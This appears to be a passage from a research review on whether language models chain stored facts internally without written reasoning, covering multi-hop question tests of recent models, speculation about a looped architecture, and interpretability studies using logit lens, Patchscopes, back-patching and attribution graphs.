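| How the question identifies the city | Steps to the element | Attempts per model | Astra correct | Sol correct |
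|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani left the answers out of the forum post so that models wouldn't train on them. But each version reveals an intermediate result of the next: Einstein's birth city is Ulm, the river is the Danube, and the capital is Belgrade.

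The difference between 70 and 62 per cent could easily be chance, but the fall from 62 to 20 per cent is too large for that, even with only four correct answers out of 20 on the longest version. Because the sample is so small, Astra's true success rate on that version could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 per cent. Its score may also be little better than guessing. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that knew only that it had to count the letters could guess among seven elements and be right about 14 per cent of the time.

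Einstein's birthplace is an easy fact that Astra can surely recall. If it recalled Ulm on 95 per cent of attempts and then did as well as when the question names Ulm, it would have answered about 59 per cent correctly. The lower accuracy therefore comes from the fact's position in the chain. It has to be recalled first, which delays every later step. A chain of five steps may only just fit into the network, in which case adding even the easiest step would leave no room for the last one.

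A model may also get from Ulm to the Danube more easily when it reads the city's name than when it has to work the name out. The city's full name in German is Ulm an der Donau, "Ulm on the Danube", so the model may associate "Ulm" with the Danube almost directly, much as it associates "the 17th US president" with Andrew Johnson. That would explain why replacing "the Danube" with a description involving Ulm made so little difference. When the model has to derive Ulm from Einstein, its internal vector for the city may lack this association, so that one extra description adds two lookups, from Einstein to Ulm and from Ulm to the Danube.

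A third possibility is that Einstein's name misleads the model, since he also lived in Berlin and Bern, both capitals. One could test this by describing Ulm differently, such as the city whose minster was the world's tallest church for more than a century. Accuracy should recover if Einstein's associations are the problem, but stay low if the chain is too long.

A shortcut may explain some of Astra's correct answers to the longer versions of the question. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could identify the right one without using the geography. If Astra had always done this, all four versions would have been equally easy, but its accuracy fell as the description grew longer. This drop also rules out a simple bias toward the correct element, because the answer is the same in every version.

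More steps didn't always make a question harder. In another pair, the shorter question asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The longer one describes sake only as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra answered both correctly every time, while Sol never got the shorter one right and got the longer one right on one in 20 attempts. A model that recognises Japan's flag could probably go straight to the grain without considering any drink, so the longer question may not require two more lookups. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps in some questions but thinks this is unlikely for most of them.

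Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani describes the test as less systematic than other work and suggests that someone add error bars and test more models. Twenty attempts at one question measure how consistently a model answers it, not how well the model would answer other questions with the same number of hops. The test also doesn't measure a compositionality gap, because it doesn't ask about each fact separately.

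A broader set of tests also points to a real improvement. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the length of task, in human working time, that models complete half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it was about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied most of the same tests to Astra. On a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.5. The task is classed as abstract reasoning rather than knowledge, so the links are probably given in the prompt, as they were in Greenblatt's tables.

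The estimate of Astra's overall horizon ranges from eight minutes to an hour. It depends heavily on assumptions about longer tasks, because Astra scored nearly perfectly on many of the existing ones. Yet Subramani thinks the multi-hop questions Astra misses would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes. Chaining stored facts therefore seems unusually hard for Astra compared with other things it can do without written reasoning.

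### What is known about Astra's layers

Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared Astra to a 2025 research model that can run the same layers many times before producing each token. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that only part of the network loops.

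OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here is the longest sequence of steps between input and output, counting a layer each time it runs. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times and so has the same depth as an ordinary eight-layer network.

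Pachocki's figure therefore limits how much looping there can be but doesn't show that there is any. As Raschka points out, OpenAI could have reached the same depth by adding ordinary layers. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited their use of looping, which would amount to admitting that they used it. But a few days after the release, Raschka still described the architecture as highly likely but officially unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch does not discuss it.

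If Astra does loop, its extra passes could explain why it chains facts better than Sol. In small models, a loop lets the second hop use facts stored in layers the first pass has already gone through. Subramani suggests that Astra benefits in the same way, even if its total depth is no more than twice GPT-4's. An internal vector can also carry much more information between passes than a single written token can.

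The number of passes would then matter more than the total depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a rough guess of three or four passes for Astra. If each pass allowed about one lookup, that would fit Subramani's estimate of four or five hops fairly well, though that estimate is also a rough guess.

Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. Astra also improved greatly on tasks that don't seem to depend on chains of stored facts, including visual puzzles and questions about causes. Better access to stored facts wouldn't explain those gains, though the extra computation in each loop might. Two-hop accuracy had already risen from about 10 per cent for GPT-4 to 60 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so unless Gemini also loops, other changes can produce improvements of this size. Raschka attributes most of Astra's overall performance to better training methods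 and data. Subramani reports that OpenAI credits greater intelligence rather than looping, and objects that this explanation omits the mechanism that lets the model perform more steps.

OpenAI could test the hypothesis by running Astra with fewer passes, or by training a version without loops on the same data. Outsiders could give Astra and Sol the questions that Yang and colleagues filtered to remove shortcuts. If earlier models did worse on years than on countries because they lacked second copies of facts about years, the gap between years and countries should be much smaller for Astra than for Sol, since a looped model needs such copies less. If both models did equally well on years, looping would look less important.

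### Successes and failures as evidence

How strongly a result favours reuse depends on how much more probable it is if a model chains facts than if it relies on shortcuts:

strength of evidence = P(result | chaining) / P(result | shortcuts).

For Greenblatt's two-hop successes, this ratio is large. A model with only memorised links and good guesses should score below 5 per cent, but Opus 4 scored 17 per cent without filler and 31 per cent with it. The argument holds even if we disregard Gemini because of the doubts about its reasoning. It doesn't apply to GPT-4, whose 9.7 per cent on two hops is only a little above the guessing level and whose 3.9 per cent on three hops is within it.

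The earlier failures are much weaker evidence for shortcuts. A model that relied on shortcuts would fail when researchers removed them, but so would a model that could chain facts and had stored the second fact in the wrong layer, like the standard transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained. Balesni and colleagues describe the earlier research on two-hop questions as mixed and hard to interpret. The better evidence came from successes, such as the higher scores that Yang and colleagues found when they left possible shortcuts in.

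Success on invented chains favours reuse more strongly than the earlier failures favoured shortcuts, at least if "reuse" means applying a lookup to a result the model has just computed. It doesn't show that the models reuse a single stored copy of each fact, or that they chain facts in everyday use. A model that can chain facts may still use a direct link when the question offers one, as a question about a famous author's birth year often does and a question about copper and the Nobel Prize does not.

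Astra's scores are higher than those in Greenblatt's test, but they come from a few questions, without his controls for guessing. Testing Astra on his four-hop questions would be more informative. In January, every model scored at or near chance on those questions, so even a score of 30 per cent would be hard to explain without chaining.

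## Looking inside models that answer two-hop questions

When a model could have answered a question by either route, as with one about a famous author's birth year, researchers have to look inside the model to find out which it took. This requires the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all older than Gemini 3 Pro and Astra.

### Gaps and traces on the same tasks

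Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap and the internal traces of the intermediate step on the same tasks, so we can compare the two directly. They did not state the task in their prompts, to avoid steering the model towards chaining. A prompt might simply pair *Heartbreak Hotel* with 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born.

In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often the model got every step right had no straight-line relation to how often it combined the steps (r² = 0.00, where r² is the share of variation in one that such a relation with the other explains). Many more models were tested on four of the tasks. Across the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72 to 39 per cent, mostly among the smaller models, and an instruction-tuned version of the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did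 no better than the one with 70 billion. Written reasoning narrowed the gap less for DeepSeek's models (from 41 to 31 per cent) than for OpenAI's (from 49 to 18).

They looked for the intermediate step by applying the logit lens at every layer to the tokens between the start of the input and the answer. Each item's score was 1 divided by the best rank that the intermediate word reached, so 1 means it was the lens's top word at some layer and token, and 0.1 means it never rose above tenth place. They scored only items on which the model got both the steps and the combination right, leaving out the six tasks with fewer than ten such items and keeping the other twelve.

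About 82 per cent of the items scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate word was usually either near the top of the list or far down it. The antonym-to-Spanish task was at the high extreme and the film-to-birth-year task at the low one. A task's form did not reliably predict which group it fell into. For example, adding 10 and doubling left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling.

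The strength of the trace was only weakly related to how accurately the model did a task (r² = 0.22). With twelve tasks, chance alone would produce a relation at least that strong about one time in eight. The relation was even weaker in three of the four other models tested. This supports the point made earlier with the invented Models A and B, that we can't tell from the size of a gap which route a model takes when it succeeds.

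When a model gets a two-hop question wrong, it may still have completed the first step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately and found that the intermediate word was often clearly visible inside the model even when the answer was wrong. The word was harder to see in failures when all tasks were pooled, but they attributed that difference to the mix of tasks. In the failures where the word was visible, the model seems to have found the antonym or the country and then gone wrong.

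### Tasks that one step can solve

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model skips the intermediate step when the arrangement of its word vectors makes a direct step easy. A model has an embedding for each word it reads and another vector, a column of the matrix *W*, for each word it can write. In some tasks, the difference between the vector for the input and the vector for the answer might be about the same for every item. The invented vectors in the table have two numbers each, while a real model's have thousands.

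| Task | Input | Answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film to director's birth year | film A (1, 2) | 1942 (4, 3) | (3, 1) |
| | film B (2, 5) | 1946 (5, 6) | (3, 1) |
| Antonym in Spanish | big (2, 1) | pequeño (4, 4) | (2, 3) |
| | hot (4, 5) | frío (1, 3) | (−3, −2) |

A model could do the first task by adding (3, 1) to the vector for any film, without representing a director. Adding a constant vector is called a translation, in the geometric sense. No single vector works for the second task, so the model would need another method, such as finding the antonym first.

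To measure how well a translation fits a real task, Khandelwal and Pavlick took 100 items and found the vector *b* that best leads from the inputs to the answers. This is the average answer vector minus the average input vector:

*b* = *ȳ* − *x̄*.

They then compared *x* + *b* with the actual answer vector on the remaining items, using cosine similarity. The trace of the intermediate word was weaker where the translation fitted better (r² = 0.65). The relation was about as strong in four other models, including a larger Llama 3 and two versions of OLMo.

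Part of this relation may come from the type of answer. We can rewrite the prediction as

*x* + *b* = *ȳ* + (*x* − *x̄*).

If the inputs differ little from their average, the prediction is close to the average answer for every item, and it will score well whenever the answers resemble one another, as birth years probably do. Film titles also tend to have several tokens, whose embeddings Khandelwal and Pavlick averaged, and this makes the inputs more alike. A translation could then fit the film task well without identifying the right year for any film. One of their comparisons is compatible with this. The fit of the second step alone, which has the same answers as the full task, predicted the type of processing fairly well (r² = 0.51), while the fit of the first step didn't (r² = 0.02). Subtracting the score from always predicting the average answer would show how much of the relation between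 fit and type of processing remains.

They also did not test whether the model adds such a vector. If it does, the shortcut is unusual because one rule would serve a whole task instead of one item. The model would be reusing an operation, but not one of the two the experimenter had in mind.

### Evidence for each hop separately

Yang and colleagues studied prompts like the one about "Superstition", looking for small changes in internal states instead of a clearly visible word. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on their dataset, TwoHopFact, which has 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. Unlike Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts, these name both relations.

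For the first hop, they compared "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same prompt about "Thriller". They applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and checked whether the first token of Stevie Wonder's name was more probable with his own song. By chance, it would be more probable 50 per cent of the time. At the best layer, it was more probable 71 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 78 per cent in the largest. When they instead kept the song and replaced "the singer" with "a plagiarist", the figures were 63 and 76 per cent.

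The test is lenient because a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise to near certainty. In the smallest model, the 71 per cent also comes from the last layer, whose output at the song's title can no longer reach the end of the prompt. The model may have been preparing to write the name there instead of passing it on.

For the second hop, they intervened. Let *R*(*h*) be the log probability of the bridge entity that the lens reads from a vector *h*. They moved *h* very slightly in the direction that raises *R* fastest:

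new *h* = *h* + α∇*R*(*h*).

They then checked whether strengthening the bridge made the model's output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", as it should if the upper layers use the bridge. It did in 64, 65 and 61 per cent of prompts for the three model sizes, again at the best layer, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The rate did not improve with model size, which fits Press and colleagues' finding that the gap in GPT-3 stayed about the same as the models grew.

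In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Given the tests' separate success rates of 71 and 64 per cent, we would expect both to succeed on about 45 per cent of prompts if their results were unrelated. This calculation is rough because the best layers differ, but the combined figure adds little to the separate ones. If the model chained facts on some prompts and used another route on the rest, the two successes should tend to occur on the same prompts.

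Results also varied widely by question type. In the largest model, both tests succeeded on more than 64 per cent of prompts for up to 12 of the 52 types. One type that passed this threshold in all three models asks for the national anthem of an indirectly identified country. This agrees with the results from SOCRATES, where models did best when the bridge was a country. Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they tested one layer at a time, and a model may spread information over several layers and tokens.

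### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied why a model still fails when it knows both facts and forms the bridge. In a question such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers made 82,020 questions from Wikidata. For each model, they removed the ones it could still answer without the song's title or without the first relation (as in "The spouse of *Imagine* is"). They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it failed despite knowing both facts.

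They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the last token of the title and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable, counting only the items where it did.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, correct items | Bridge, failed items | Answer, correct items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
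| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model the bridge came before the answer, as in the small transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained. Between the two, information moved from the title to the end of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues detected this by blocking attention from the last token to the title for seven layers at a time, which often changed the output.

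They invented a method called back-patching to test whether the second hop had started too late. They recorded a vector at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer, then let the model continue as usual. They tried every pair of layers and counted a failed question as recovered if any pair produced the right answer.

| Model | Recovered at the title (%) | Recovered at the last token (%) |
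|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 62 |

Back-patching takes a vector from the model's own attempt at a question and feeds it into an earlier layer. It adds no facts and changes no weights, so whatever produced the right answer must already have been in the model. In the example of the model that looks up birth years in layer 10 but identifies Boyne only in layer 20, moving the vector from layer 20 back to layer 8 would let the lookup work. The facts and the lookup were present in the original run, but the model identified Boyne too late to use them. A looped transformer does something similar for every question by running it through the same layers again.

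Counting a failure as recovered if any pair of layers produces the right answer inflates the recovery rates. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39 per cent of failures would count as recovered. Neighbouring pairs probably have similar effects, so accidents would be rarer than this, but if the right answer was already a close second, almost any disturbance could bring it to the top. A useful control would be to insert vectors from unrelated questions and count recoveries in the same way.

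The layers where back-patching worked best are some evidence that its successes were not accidental. In LLaMA-2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best when it moved vectors from upper layers to low ones, as the explanation predicts. For back-patching at the title, however, the best vectors came from lower layers, where the model was still working out the bridge. Those recoveries, which include the highest figure of 66 per cent, may have repaired the first hop instead of giving the second hop access to more layers.

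Direct evidence that the bridge appears late in failures is weak. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in failures, by 0.2 to 3 layers, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. In five of the models, information also seemed to leave the title earlier in failures, so the model may sometimes pass information on before the bridge is complete.

It is harder to explain why the right answer could be read at the last token in 33 to 65 per cent of failures. The model may have completed both hops and then given a wrong answer, or the second hop may have happened only during the readout. Patchscopes puts the vector into a new run, where it passes through more layers. If the vector encodes Lennon, that run could look up his wife. Reading the answer would then show only that the model could have found it with more processing, as back-patching also shows.

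### Longer chains

Models may resolve hops less strictly in order when questions have more of them. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions for which GPT-J and Llama 3 8B got both the final answer and every single-hop fact right. On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the head entity at layer 5.6, which couldn't happen if the model strictly worked through one hop after another.

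The paper proposes that early layers recall many related facts at once, with varying strength, and that attention in later layers selects the answer from among them. On this view, step-by-step recall is only the most common pattern, and back-patching works because it strengthens the early recall of later facts. The paper also cites a finding that models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact.

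That finding and the early answers could also arise if the models used direct links on some of these questions. The study did not filter out shortcuts, and many MQuAKE answers are common, such as "United States of America", which a model could predict before it has identified anyone. Patchscopes may also have completed part of the chain itself. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a mechanism found on two-hop questions extends to longer ones, especially since Biran and colleagues tested only two hops.

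### Two routes to Austin

The Dallas question shows that one answer can have two sources. To trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for its feed-forward blocks, made up of 30 million features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable ideas such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph showing how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the possible outputs.

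In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Together with features that promote naming a capital, these lead to "Austin". But the graph also has direct positive links from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning exists alongside shortcut reasoning.

The researchers tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unaffected but weakened the features that promote naming a capital. The model therefore seems to handle the state and the relation separately, as we would expect if it can reuse either one in other combinations.

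In the experiment that produced "Sacramento", the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features while the prompt still named Dallas. The direct links from Dallas were not strong enough to preserve the original answer. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and replacements that were not US states sometimes needed stronger activation. The experiment shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributes without intervention.

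This case complicates Khandelwal and Pavlick's two categories. Their method would probably classify the Dallas answer as compositional if it detected Texas, even though a direct route also supported the answer.

It is also a favourable case, because Lindsey and colleagues selected the examples they describe and got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why information moved from one token to another. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, now offers a graph of the Dallas prompt in a small Qwen model that also breaks attention down into interpretable parts.

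### Intermediate results that go undetected or unused

When researchers find no trace of a film's director inside a model, the model may still have represented him in a form that their method can't read. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes and got broadly similar results, although the relation with the geometry was weaker (r² = 0.30). This makes it less likely that their first method missed the director, but both methods look for the first token of his name. A model could represent a director well enough to find his birth year without being close to writing his name.

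A causal test could change a hidden intermediate answer without first decoding it into a word. For example, a researcher could train a simple classifier to recognise a film's director from the model's internal vectors, then replace only the component that distinguishes Martin Scorsese's films from Steven Spielberg's. If the model's answer for the director's birth year changed from 1942 to 1946, the model was using some information about the director. The researcher would need to find the component with prompts that ask only for the director, because otherwise it might encode the birth year instead. If the edit changed the answer to "Who directed this film?" but not the birth year, that would be much better evidence for a direct route from film to year than the logit lens failing to show the director's name.

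The opposite error is to find an intermediate result and assume that the model uses it. *Opening the Black Box* points out that correlational analysis proves only that information is present. For example, the small models that Wang and colleagues trained represented the bridge entity long before it had much effect on their answers.

Patching can test whether a model uses an intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with pairs of tasks that share a first step, putting an internal state from an antonym-to-German item into an antonym-to-Spanish one. For example, the first item might be "big", which leads through "small" to *klein*, and the second "hot", which leads through "cold" to *frío*. If the inserted state carries "small" and the model uses it in the Spanish step, the model should move towards *pequeño*, which is not the answer to either item. If *klein* becomes more likely,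 that might mean only that the state already contained the German answer or an instruction to translate into German.

For items with a visible intermediate word, the patch lowered the average score of the original Spanish answer by 0.95. It raised the score of answers like *pequeño* by 0.20 and that of answers like *klein* by 0.24. The model therefore sometimes applied the Spanish step to an antonym it had found for another question, which is evidence that it can reuse that operation. But the patch lowered the old answer's score much more than it raised the new combination's. In the arithmetic tasks, it mainly raised the score of the finished answer to the other problem, and in the tasks about companies, it had smaller effects. A readable intermediate word was thus a better sign of reuse in some tasks than in others.

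The film task is the clearest example of direct processing, but it could not be part of this experiment because no other task on the list begins by going from a film to its director. The evidence for direct processing in that task is therefore only the absence of a trace of the director.

Interventions can also give misleading results when a model has more than one route to an answer. If one removed Texas from the Dallas question and Claude still answered "Austin", Texas might still have contributed to the original answer, with the direct links compensating once it was removed. To separate the two routes, a researcher would have to block the route through Texas, the direct links, and then both at once. If Claude still answered "Austin" under either block alone but not under both, each route would be sufficient by itself, and neither could be singled out as the one the model used.
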